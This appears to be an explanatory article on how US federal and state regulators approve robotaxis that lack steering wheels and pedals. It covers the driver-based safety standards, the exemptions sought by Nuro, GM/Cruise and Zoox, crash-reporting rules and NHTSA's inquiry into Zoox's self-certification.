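# How Regulators Approve Robotaxis Without Steering Wheels or Pedals

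## How an ordinary car reaches the road, and which rules assume a driver

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on request while software does all of the driving. Most robotaxis on American roads are conventional models to which a company has added sensors and computers, so they still have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, though nobody uses them during a ride. Tesla and Zoox, a company that Amazon owns, have gone further and built cars with no manual controls at all. (Manual controls are the wheel, pedals, mirrors, levers and switches with which a person drives.)

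Cars without manual controls have given regulators far more trouble, because governments wrote their safety rules for vehicles with a driver. By early December 2026, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had let one such passenger car into commercial service, under an exemption. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Tesla declared that its Cybercab met every standard instead of asking for an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that declaration after the car went into service in Austin, Texas. The agency is also rewriting the standards.

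None of this makes much sense without knowing how a car with a driver gets to the road.

### Two systems for approving a new car

In the United States, no official approves a new model before it goes on sale. Congress set up this system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and NHTSA runs it through the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are numbered rules on avoiding crashes, protecting people during them and limiting the harm afterwards. The Act requires each standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. The last requirement matters for driverless cars because a federal standard can set a stopping distance in metres but can't simply require a car to drive sensibly.

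NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) describes how a new manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, a process called self-certification. The company works out which standards apply to its vehicle and uses what the Act calls "reasonable care" to satisfy itself that the vehicle meets them all. NHTSA encourages companies to run the tests in the standards but does not supervise them. The company then fixes a permanent label to the car, normally on the door or door frame next to the driver's seat, stating that the car "conforms to all applicable Federal motor vehicle safety, bumper, and theft prevention standards". After that it can sell the car. It must also send NHTSA its name and a description of its products, but this is not a request for permission, since the deadline is 30 days after production starts.

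NHTSA checks cars later, through compliance tests it has run since 1968, but a car that passes earns no certificate or sticker. A company that finds that its own cars breach a standard has five working days to tell the agency, and it must then notify owners and dealers and fix the problem, usually for free. NHTSA can also find a breach itself and order a recall, and fines can run to $27,168 for each violation. The same duties apply to any defect that affects safety, whether or not a standard covers the part, so a car that meets every standard can still be recalled.

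Europe and much of Asia require approval before sale, under a system called type approval. The maker submits an example of the new model and its technical documents to a national authority or a test body the authority has appointed. If the example passes, the authority certifies that "type" of vehicle. Every car produced must match the approved example, and the authority can inspect the factory to check. Many of these countries negotiate shared technical rules through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe and accept one another's approvals.

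The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and the UN one "verify-but-trust". It also argues that many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy, since a company that bears full responsibility has reason to test with a wide margin for error. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the incentive it describes is real for a part such as an airbag, where everybody agrees on what the rule means and the only doubt is whether the part will pass.

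If a car has no brake pedal, it can also be unclear whether the rule applies to it at all. Under type approval, the maker has to settle that with the authority before the first sale. Under self-certification, the maker decides on its own and may learn that the regulator disagrees only when the cars are already carrying people.

### Three questions, and who answers them

Federal law governs the vehicle, and the states govern its use on the road. AAMVA, the association of U.S. and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, describes its members' work as driver licensing, vehicle registration and titling, and safety enforcement. NHTSA does not license drivers or taxis, and a state may not impose a brake standard that differs from the federal one.

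For a robotaxi, it helps to keep three questions apart:

1. May a company build and sell this vehicle?
2. May the vehicle run on public roads with no human driver?
3. May it carry passengers who pay?

Hardly anyone notices that an ordinary taxi has to meet three separate requirements. The carmaker certifies the vehicle, the driver's licence ensures that there is a competent human driver, and a taxi licence from the city or state permits the taxi service.

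Driving software is part of the vehicle, which the federal government regulates, but it also does the job of the driver, whom the states regulate. The states have acted without waiting for a federal solution. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports that they have taken a variety of approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA. The agency now aims to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, but for now a company must deal with both levels of government.

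A robotaxi service may need more than one approval from a single state. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, wanted to serve more of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The California Public Utilities Commission approved the passenger safety plan for the same cars and places almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

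### The standards that presuppose a driver

In November 2015 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google thought the controls were unnecessary and worried that they would make the car less safe, because passengers might use them to override the software at a bad moment. NHTSA (2016) replied the following February, standard by standard, and its reply is still a good guide to which rules assume a driver.

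The brake standard is the clearest example of a rule that assumes a driver. Standard No. 135 is meant to ensure safe braking in normal and emergency driving, and most of it concerns how the car performs. But paragraph S5.3.1 requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", according to the text in force in August 2026 in eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*. Google argued that its software could apply the brakes electronically and meet every performance test. NHTSA acknowledged this but said it made no difference, because the standard requires a foot control and the car had none. The standard also defines stopping distance as the distance a car travels from the moment someone applies force to the brake control, so the measurement has no starting point in a car without that control. Brake warning lights must also be "in clear view of the driver".

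Standard No. 111 covers mirrors and the rear-view camera image, which let the driver see what is beside and behind the car, including anyone standing behind it when it reverses. NHTSA was willing to read "driver" here as the software, so the view could go to the software's sensors instead of a person's eyes. But the test for the camera image depends on the position of the driver's eyes, which software does not have, and the agency had no other way to show that the sensors informed the software as well as mirrors inform a person.

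Standard No. 104 covers windscreen wipers and is meant to keep enough of the glass clear in bad weather for the driver to see out. The size and position of the area the wipers must clear depend partly on a reference line through the centre of the driver's seat. Google's car had a front left seat, but NHTSA did not consider it a driver's seat, so Google could not certify that the car met the rule as written. NHTSA added that it might have to consider whether a car that no human can drive needs wipers for safety at all. The answer probably depends on where the designers put the cameras.

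Turn signals fall under No. 108, the lighting standard. A signal has to cancel itself when the steering wheel turns back, so that a driver who forgets to turn it off doesn't mislead others. Google's car cancelled its signals based on the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the wheels, and NHTSA agreed that the rule's drafters would have wanted this. But the same provision also requires a "manually operated control" that can cancel the signal, and another paragraph requires a headlamp switch that works by a simple movement of "the driver's hand or foot". The agency did not think it could set aside those words through interpretation.

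The regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system", and several other rules depend on where that person sits. Standard No. 101, for example, requires the controls to be within reach of a driver wearing a seat belt and the warning lights to be visible to that driver. The certification label also belongs next to the driver's seat.

NHTSA decided that the self-driving system was the driver of Google's car, accepting that a driver need not be a person. The decision settled much less than the headlines suggested. As NHTSA explained, the company still has to show that the software meets rules written around a human body. Some of these rules become easy to meet when the software is the driver, but others become impossible because it has no foot, seat or eye height.

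NHTSA agreed with Google that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, but some come close to requiring one unintentionally. No. 126 covers electronic stability control, which helps a skidding car hold its course. Its test procedures specify the angle of the steering wheel in degrees, and NHTSA agreed that a car without a wheel could not certify to them. TTNews' *US to Ease Rules Hindering Tesla's Self-Driving Cybercab* (2025) is therefore accurate in reporting that the standards "effectively" require human driving controls.

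NHTSA gave Google two reasons why it could not simply declare all these rules pointless for a driverless car. First, an interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot change its clear language, and the pedal rule is unambiguous. Second, the agency said it could not find that a car met a standard unless it had a test procedure or some other way to verify this.

The second reason has weakened since. NHTSA (2020) restated what it called its longstanding position, that the test procedures in the standards bind the agency in its own compliance tests, and that a manufacturer need not design a car so that NHTSA can test it that way. On this view, a car without a steering wheel no longer fails No. 126 merely because the test calls for one. A missing pedal is still a problem, because the rule itself requires a pedal. A company that certifies a car without controls therefore has to decide which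 of the old assumptions are requirements and which are only test instructions, and be able to defend those decisions.

NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), which invites comments on the company's application for a temporary exemption, lists eight standards that the Zoox car does not fully meet. Four are the brake, rear-visibility, wiper and lighting standards above. The others cover windscreen defrosting, glazing, and the protection of occupants when they hit the interior or the car crashes. Under the general rule described in the notice, a company may not build for sale, sell or put into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails any applicable standard, with limited exceptions that include temporary exemptions. NHTSA can also change the standards. It proposed to do so for defrosters and wipers in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), and then for brakes in a proposal that *How NHTSA’s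 FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (Shete, 2026) dates to 26 June. In October, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported a similar plan for lighting.

### The same software in two cars

Software that can replace a driver is called an automated driving system, or ADS. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". Here, the driving task means steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road, with no person ready to take over. By contrast, the driver-assistance systems in many private cars steer and control speed while a human supervises.

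An ADS need not be able to drive everywhere. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of places, speeds, weather and times of day it was designed for. A robotaxi's ODD might be certain city streets in any weather short of heavy snow, and it should not operate outside those limits. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved Waymo's expansion in 2025, it approved a larger ODD.

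In remote assistance, staff in an operations centre help a car while the ADS keeps driving, for example by confirming whether a road is really closed or suggesting a path around an obstacle. In remote driving, a person steers the car over a data link. News reports often fail to distinguish the two. TTNews wrote in 2025 of Tesla Model Y robotaxis "overseen by remote operators", which could mean either. The distinction hardly matters under the federal standards, which define the driver as an occupant of the car behind its steering control, so a remote worker cannot be the driver.

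Waymo's early purpose-built car, the Firefly, could run without manual controls, but Digital Trends reported that Waymo added a steering wheel and pedals to satisfy regulations. The company went on to put its automated driving system (ADS) in Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivans and Jaguar I-Pace crossovers, which keep their factory-installed steering wheels and pedals. Chrysler and Jaguar certify these models like any others, and an NHTSA tester could press the brake pedal in one and measure the stop. Waymo needs no federal exemption for these cars, even though nobody will press the pedals on a paid ride, because the standards regulate a car's equipment and performance and don't require anyone to use the controls.

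A car that meets the federal standards no longer does if its steering wheel and pedals are removed, even if its software is unchanged. A company also can't buy a certified Jaguar and remove the pedals afterwards, because federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses to disable equipment that a standard requires. The company needs an exemption, new standards or, if Tesla turns out to be right about the Cybercab, an interpretation of the existing standards under which the car passes.

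| | Taxi with a human driver | Robotaxi that keeps its manual controls | Robotaxi without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company build and sell it? | Yes, once the maker certifies it | Yes, once the maker certifies it | Only with an exemption or a change in the standards, unless a maker's certification survives NHTSA's scrutiny |
| May it run with no human driver? | Does not arise; the driver holds a licence | Depends on the state | Depends on the state and on any terms in the exemption |
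| May it carry paying passengers? | Yes, with a taxi licence | Depends on the state or city | Depends on the state or city and on any terms in the exemption |

NHTSA can attach terms to an exemption, including terms on how the company operates the cars, and change them later by letter (bottom right of the table). Because Zoox's cars lack manual controls and need an exemption, NHTSA gains a direct say over Zoox's service that it does not have over Waymo's.

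The federal standards regulate pedals but contain no driving test for an ADS, which is odd if the public is worried about the software. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the government was still working in July on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that the pedal rule was never meant to check software, and nobody designed the system to work this way. NHTSA framed its task the same way in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), when it asked the public how to test vehicles that lack manual controls. Just Auto reports that vehicles with manual controls would remain subject to the current rules under the agency's brake proposal.

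### Recalls and crash reports

Federal law does reach the software in either car through its power over defects. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about crash reporting, states that an automated driving system is "motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act. A dangerous flaw in the code is therefore a defect like a cracked axle, and the manufacturer has the same five working days to report it and the same duty to fix it. Not long before winning its exemption, Zoox recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke.

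NHTSA needs crash reports to find such flaws, and since 2021 it has required companies to submit them under its Standing General Order. The order applies only to the companies named in it, 106 as of May 2026, and covers both ADS and the more advanced driver-assistance systems. A crash counts if the system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before, which includes cases where the software hands control to a person just before impact.

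For a car with an ADS, the company has five calendar days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. The order usually doesn't cover near misses or scrapes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. The reporting period starts when the company learns of an alleged crash, whether from a lawsuit, a news story or the car's own data, even if it has not confirmed the facts.

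NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, 2,810 of them in the five-day category, compared with 3,704 for driver assistance. These numbers don't show which is safer, because the order requires companies to report minor crashes only when an ADS was driving. Companies also do not have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA acknowledges this limit, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism and saying it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It publishes the reports every month, with some redactions, and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

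## The first exemption requests: Nuro's delivery vehicle and GM's cars

A company that wants to sell a car without a brake pedal can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption from the standards the car doesn't meet. Nuro, which builds driverless delivery vehicles, applied for one in October 2018 and received it in February 2020. General Motors (GM) requested exemptions for two passenger cars, one in January 2018 and the other in February 2022, but withdrew both requests before NHTSA ruled on them.

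### How a commercial exemption works

NHTSA's power to exempt vehicles comes from 49 U.S.C. § 30113, *General exemptions*, and dates to an amendment Congress passed in 1968. The agency applies it through Part 555 of its regulations. To grant an exemption, it must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act, and that the request meets at least one of four grounds.

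| Ground | What the company must show | Limit on numbers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, and the company has tried in good faith to comply | No cap, but only for companies that built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their latest year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
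| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would make it easier to develop or test the vehicle and would not unreasonably lower its safety | 2,500 sold in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | Compliance would stop the company selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 sold in any 12 months | 2 years |

The hardship ground has no cap and lasts a year longer, but it suits a small carmaker that needs time to fit a new kind of airbag, rather than a start-up that never intends to fit a pedal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, a company that claims hardship must supply three years of accounts and estimate when it will either meet the standard or stop building the vehicle. This makes the cap of 2,500 vehicles hard for such a start-up to avoid, and Congress has considered bills to raise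 it.

The application names the parts of each standard that the company wants to skip and explains why an exemption would serve the public. An application on the equal-safety ground must also include test results showing how far the vehicle falls short of the standards and a detailed analysis of why it is at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets them. NHTSA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments, normally for 30 days. It holds no hearing, though anyone may ask for an informal meeting. It then grants or denies the application and publishes its reasons. Neither the statute nor Part 555 sets a deadline for that decision, and this mattered a great deal to GM.

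A grant normally takes effect on the day NHTSA publishes it, and each vehicle must carry a label listing the standards it doesn't meet. The two- or three-year period limits how long the company may build vehicles, not how long it may use them. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the terms of a grant apply to each vehicle for its whole life. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before the period ends can keep building until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false or misleading information.

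NHTSA tried to speed up the start of this process in December 2018. Its *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* removed the requirement that the agency find an application complete before asking for public comment. The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, argued in its comments on GM's first petition that NHTSA had to withdraw the change, consult on it properly and suspend every pending exemption request in the meantime. The change stayed in force, but NHTSA's current guidance lets the agency announce an application and wait for missing information before it asks for comments, which restores something like the old check.

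### Nuro's R2

Nuro's R2 is an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph and no room for people. Nuro planned to run the vehicles itself, carrying goods from grocers and other shops to nearby customers. Software does almost all of the driving, and a remote operator can take over if needed.

According to NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), the R2 is a low-speed vehicle, a class of four-wheeled vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph and have a maximum loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. NHTSA created the class in 1998 because people had begun driving vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads. These vehicles had to meet only one standard, No. 500, which requires a short list of equipment that doesn't include controls for a human driver. Nuro therefore needed no exemption to leave out the steering wheel, pedals and seats. Nuro certified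 its earlier R1, which also carried no people, in the usual way and used it to deliver groceries for a Kroger store in Scottsdale, Arizona, from December 2018.

Nuro asked to be exempted from three other requirements on the list: mirrors, a windscreen of approved safety glass, and a reversing camera image that switches off soon after the vehicle stops reversing. To decide whether this would make the R2 less safe, NHTSA compared it with an otherwise identical vehicle that met all three.

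The R2's software relied on cameras and other sensors, so it didn't need mirrors. Removing them might also slightly reduce injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, because mirrors stick out. A windscreen lets a driver see the road and protects the people inside, but the R2 carried no people. The camera rule keeps a driver from being distracted while moving forward, which isn't a concern for software that can process every camera's images at once.

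Nuro also argued that a rigid windscreen would spoil the soft front end it had designed to protect pedestrians. NHTSA gave this argument no weight because Nuro had supplied no documentation that the front end worked. The reversing-camera test depends on the position of a driver's seat, so Nuro proposed using the remote operator's seat instead. AAMVA was "skeptical", but NHTSA accepted the idea.

NHTSA granted the exemption in February 2020 on two grounds, low emissions and equal overall safety. Nuro had applied only on the low-emission ground. AAMVA and a campaign group, Advocates for Highway Safety, objected that the electric motor had nothing to do with the missing mirrors, and Advocates worried that this ground allows some loss of safety. NHTSA replied that the statute doesn't require the exemption to be connected to the motor, but it also considered the request on the equal-safety ground,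 which allows no loss. The request met that ground because NHTSA had found the R2 no less safe than a version that complied with the standards.

The Center for Auto Safety argued that the standards have "an implicit human operator bias." A mirror rule depends on a person looking in the mirror and reacting, so the Center said a company that drops the mirror should have to prove that its software reacts as well. NHTSA disagreed because the statute calls for comparing the exempt vehicle with one that complies, and both versions of the R2 would run the same software. That reasoning is sound, but it means that NHTSA approved its first commercial exemption for a driverless vehicle without judging how well the vehicle drove. The agency left open whether it would have to judge the software if a vehicle needed many more exemptions.

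It relied on conditions instead. Nuro could build up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, or 5,000 over two years, and it had to:

- tell NHTSA within 24 hours of any crash in which an R2 was moving or another vehicle hit it, then supply crash data and a timeline of the 30 seconds beforehand;
- report every 90 days on mileage, changes to the software or the ODD, traffic violations, encounters with police and each time a remote operator took over;
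- stop the whole fleet after any cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, and restart only with NHTSA's approval;
- be able to order every R2 to stop driving as quickly as it safely could;
- obtain any state and local approvals that the law required, and keep ownership of the vehicles for life.

These terms predate the general crash-reporting order of 2021 and are stricter in that they required Nuro to report its mileage, so NHTSA could work out a crash rate.

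### GM's two petitions

GM asked for much more than Nuro. In January 2018 it sought permission for a version of its electric Chevrolet Bolt with no steering wheel, gear selector or pedals, for use in a commercial robotaxi service. According to NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*, the request covered parts of 16 standards. One example, given by Fortune (2018), was the requirement for an airbag in the steering wheel, which a car without a wheel cannot meet. Nuro could argue that a mirror on the R2 had no purpose, but General Motors (2019), in the text that NHTSA made public, argued that its car achieved the purposes of the standards through adaptations. GM asked to exempt no more than 2,500 cars a year.

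In March 2019, NHTSA announced that it was seeking public comment on both GM's and Nuro's petitions (*U.S. Department of Transportation Seeks Public Comment*), about 14 months after GM filed and five months after Nuro did. That December James Owens, the acting head of NHTSA, said he expected to move forward with such petitions "soon", according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Still Pushing Cars Without Steering Wheels, Talking With NHTSA* (2019). Owens signed Nuro's exemption two months later, but GM's petition remained undecided.

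In October 2020 GM and Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, said they would withdraw the Bolt petition and apply for an exemption for the Cruise Origin instead, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The Origin was a newer, purpose-built robotaxi with two long seats facing each other. NHTSA had not denied the Bolt petition, which had been pending for nearly three years.

GM filed the Origin petition in February 2022 (Stone, *GM's Cruise petitions NHTSA to allow it to launch AV*, 2022). It again asked for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but sought exemption from fewer standards: parts of six, covering the transmission, wipers, lights, rear visibility and two kinds of occupant protection. NHTSA asked for comments in July 2022 and extended the comment period after five requests for more time (NHTSA, *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*, 2022).

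One critic was San Francisco, where Cruise was already running driverless cars. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards these cars created, including what it called "street interference incidents". The city asked NHTSA to make such data a condition of any exemption.

Quartz reported that NHTSA still hadn't acted on the petition by July 2024. That month GM delayed the Origin indefinitely and told Cruise to focus on the next-generation Bolt.

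### Why GM dropped the Origin

In a statement published in Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Pumps Brakes On Steering Wheel-Less Autonomous Vehicle* (2024), GM said it chose the Bolt because it would be cheaper and easier to produce in large numbers and would avoid "the uncertain path to regulatory compliance in the U.S."

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and Carrier Management (2024) reported investigations by NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. GM took a $583 million charge for pausing Cruise production at a Detroit plant, and in January 2024 it said it would cut spending on Cruise by about $1 billion.

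The missing exemption and the cost of a purpose-built car help explain why GM dropped the Origin and kept the Bolt. The accident, the lost permit and the investigations don't explain that choice, because the car in the accident was a Bolt and the other two would have hurt Cruise whichever vehicle it used. NHTSA had already held the petition for about 20 months when the accident happened, and the accident probably made GM less willing to keep paying for a vehicle that NHTSA might never approve.

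GM's exemption request covering six federal standards was still unanswered when Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA had already adjusted its rules to let carmakers deploy cars without pedals or steering wheels, and that the remaining restrictions mostly came from the states. The report therefore overstated how far the federal rules had changed.

GM had also built vehicles without waiting for a decision. Cruise told staff in November 2023 that it had already produced hundreds of Origins. At the time, Part 555 exempted only vehicles built on or after the date a grant took effect, so on a plain reading a grant would not have covered those Origins. NHTSA removed that limit through an interim rule in July 2026.

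### Why a goods vehicle passed and passenger cars stalled

NHTSA never published a decision on either GM car, so any explanation is partly inference. Its reasoning about Nuro suggests why GM's requests were harder to grant.

Nuro did not need an exemption for the R2's most radical feature, its lack of driver's controls. The R2 also carried nobody, so NHTSA could show by argument alone that a windscreen would protect no one. GM's cars would carry passengers who needed protection in a crash with or without a steering wheel, so GM had to prove that its substitutes worked, and NHTSA had to check the proof.

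The comparison with a compliant twin is also awkward for a passenger car. The R2's twin was close to the R1, which already existed, while the twin of GM's first car would be a Bolt with a steering wheel and pedals. GM could say that both versions ran the same software and that nobody would touch the controls, as nobody does in Waymo's Jaguars. A critic could answer that controls let a person take over when the software fails, so whether it is safe to remove them depends partly on how good the software is. NHTSA had no standard for judging that. When Advocates for Highway Safety asked it to consider whether the R2 would brake for an object behind it, the agency replied that setting requirements for such braking would take research that wasn't feasible for an exemption covering a limited number of vehicles.

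The two requests also differed in how much harm a mistake could do. NHTSA called vehicles like the R2 "a low-risk platform" because they are light and slow and carry no occupants. That description would hardly fit a car carrying passengers in city traffic.

Nuro also needed the exemption sooner. Since December 2015, federal law has let established manufacturers test uncertified vehicles on public roads, but Nuro became a manufacturer only in 2018 and didn't qualify. It needed an exemption just to test the R2 there, whereas GM needed one only to start commercial service. The long wait therefore hurt GM less than it would have hurt Nuro, though this doesn't explain NHTSA's decision.

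Robomart, a Los Angeles company, has also applied to exempt a goods vehicle from several requirements of No. 500, the standard that applied to the R2. Its RM5 is a low-speed electric vehicle with ten lockers, which Robomart says it built only for deliveries. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* listed the application as under review in July 2026. A year earlier, according to CBT News, the agency had announced reforms that it expected to cut reviews from years to months. The Nuro precedent should make this an easy case, but NHTSA had not yet asked for public comments and planned to do so only after an initial review.

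## Zoox's first exemption: free rides as a demonstration

While GM waited for an answer about the Origin, Zoox certified its robotaxi without petitioning regulators first. On 30 June 2022, four months after GM filed its petition, Zoox certified that the car met every applicable federal standard, as any carmaker would, and it announced this in July. The car has four inward-facing seats, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025). It can drive in either direction, so it has no obvious front.

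At the time, NHTSA had never exempted a driverless passenger car, so a petition seemed unlikely to succeed. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical of Zoox, saying it meant to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

### How Zoox justified its certification

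Zoox (2022) explained its method to NHTSA under oath. It classed the vehicle as a passenger car and worked through the standards for that class. It assessed 20 of them with NHTSA's published test procedures as written and four with minor adjustments. For three more, it devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of each test unchanged. Zoox also hired many of the test houses that NHTSA uses.

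For rules that seem to require particular equipment, such as a brake pedal, Zoox relied on Congress's definition of a safety standard as a minimum level of performance, and on the fact that NHTSA had sometimes read old wording generously to accommodate useful technology. In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car with a start/stop engine that violated the literal text of Standard No. 102. It promised to update the text and, in the meantime, interpreted it to allow the design. In January 2016 it decided that a rule requiring the "service brake to be depressed" let the car apply the brake itself.

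Those precedents are real, and the second is quite close to Zoox's case. But only weeks later, NHTSA refused to show the same leniency toward Google's design without a brake pedal. It repeated that position in the 2020 notice, which Zoox quoted to show that a maker need not follow the agency's test procedures. Zoox had objected to NHTSA's position in a public comment in January 2021, so it knew the agency's view well before it attached the label. The public copy of Zoox's reply omits its answers on individual standards, including its specific argument about the pedal.

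### What NHTSA asked and what its inspectors found

NHTSA had demanded that reply on 6 September 2022 in its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*. It made 20 requests, and Zoox faced fines of up to $24,423 a day if it failed to answer fully or truthfully. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had a driver as the regulations define one and, if so, who or what it was. It asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front, because many standards treat front and rear differently. It also asked about wipers, quoting a Zoox post on Twitter that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue", although Zoox had certified the vehicle as a passenger car.

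The answers did not satisfy the agency, and on 3 March 2023 it opened an audit query, AQ23001, to examine the process and data behind the certification. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, raised concerns that Zoox might have relied on tests it had devised itself or decided that some standards didn't apply because of the car's unusual layout.

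By then the car was already on public roads in California. InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut* reported that Zoox had used its self-certification to obtain the state's permit. State rules require automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards, so a mistaken certification could also undermine the state permit.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, according to a Washington Post article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that drew on records from state regulators. In December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The car had no brake pedal, rear-view mirrors, wipers or defogger. The report did not list the missing steering wheel, because NHTSA had changed its standards in 2022.

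Zoox replied that such equipment made sense only for human drivers. That is fair for mirrors, but the inspectors also found that the windscreen was not made of the required type of glass. Glass can injure passengers in a crash whoever is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called this "a big screwup" and wondered what crash tests might reveal. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, noted that the findings did not show how well the software drove.

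In the month of the inspection report, Zoox still told California's Public Utilities Commission that the robotaxi was certified to all applicable federal standards. It had to revisit that statement with the commission the following August (Zoox, 2025).

### How the inquiry ended

Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, and NHTSA granted it and closed the inquiry on 4 August. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), counted 64 vehicles in the inquiry and called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying them instead of seeking an exemption. The exemption covered all 64 except certain 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards.

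The agency announced no fine or recall over the certification and closed the case without ruling on whether Zoox had broken the law. The law forbids a company to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Zoox maintained in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that it had certified "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It asked for the exemption on the understanding that its cars could keep running while NHTSA decided.

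This settled the status of Zoox's fleet, but NHTSA never tested its view of the pedal rule in a formal decision against a manufacturer. In March 2025, Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback* observed that if the agency accepted Zoox's certification, Tesla could follow the precedent. NHTSA didn't accept it, but Tesla later certified its Cybercab anyway.

### An exemption designed for imports

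Zoox received its exemption under Section 30114(a) of the Safety Act, a different kind from the one Nuro had won and GM had sought. Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show or display. The agency had implemented it through Part 591 of its regulations, which covers only imported vehicles. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, attributes this to "a complicated statutory history". As late as 2022, the form was called a Temporary Import Exemption application.

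NHTSA handles exemption requests involving automated driving systems through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program. From 2016 to 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for over 40 applicants, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Companies could therefore run prototypes built abroad in American cities through a route that was closed to companies building them in the United States.

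NHTSA (2025) opened the program to American-built vehicles on 24 April 2025 through an open letter from its chief counsel. It did this without first writing a new regulation, reasoning that the statute doesn't mention where a vehicle was built and that the agency could apply it directly, case by case. As of July 2026, it was still preparing a proposed rule to set out the procedure.

The process for a demonstration exemption is much simpler than the one for a commercial exemption. Agency staff exchange questions with the applicant and then send a letter. Zoox got its answer in 60 days, compared with about 16 months for Nuro.

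NHTSA's *Pre-Application Checklist* (2025) lists what an applicant should prepare, starting with the vehicles, their identification numbers, the purpose and duration of the exemption, and what will happen to the vehicles afterwards. If the vehicles will mix with the public, the applicant marks each standard as met, not met, unknown or not applicable. It must explain how it will reduce any risk from a standard the vehicle doesn't meet, and state whether it will carry enough insurance.

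For an ADS, the applicant also describes the ODD, earlier testing and any deaths or injuries. For use on public roads, it must also provide route maps, the software's shortest stopping distance from top speed, nearby school zones, staff training and state permits. This information is useful, but the applicant does not have to prove equal overall safety.

### What Zoox could and could not do

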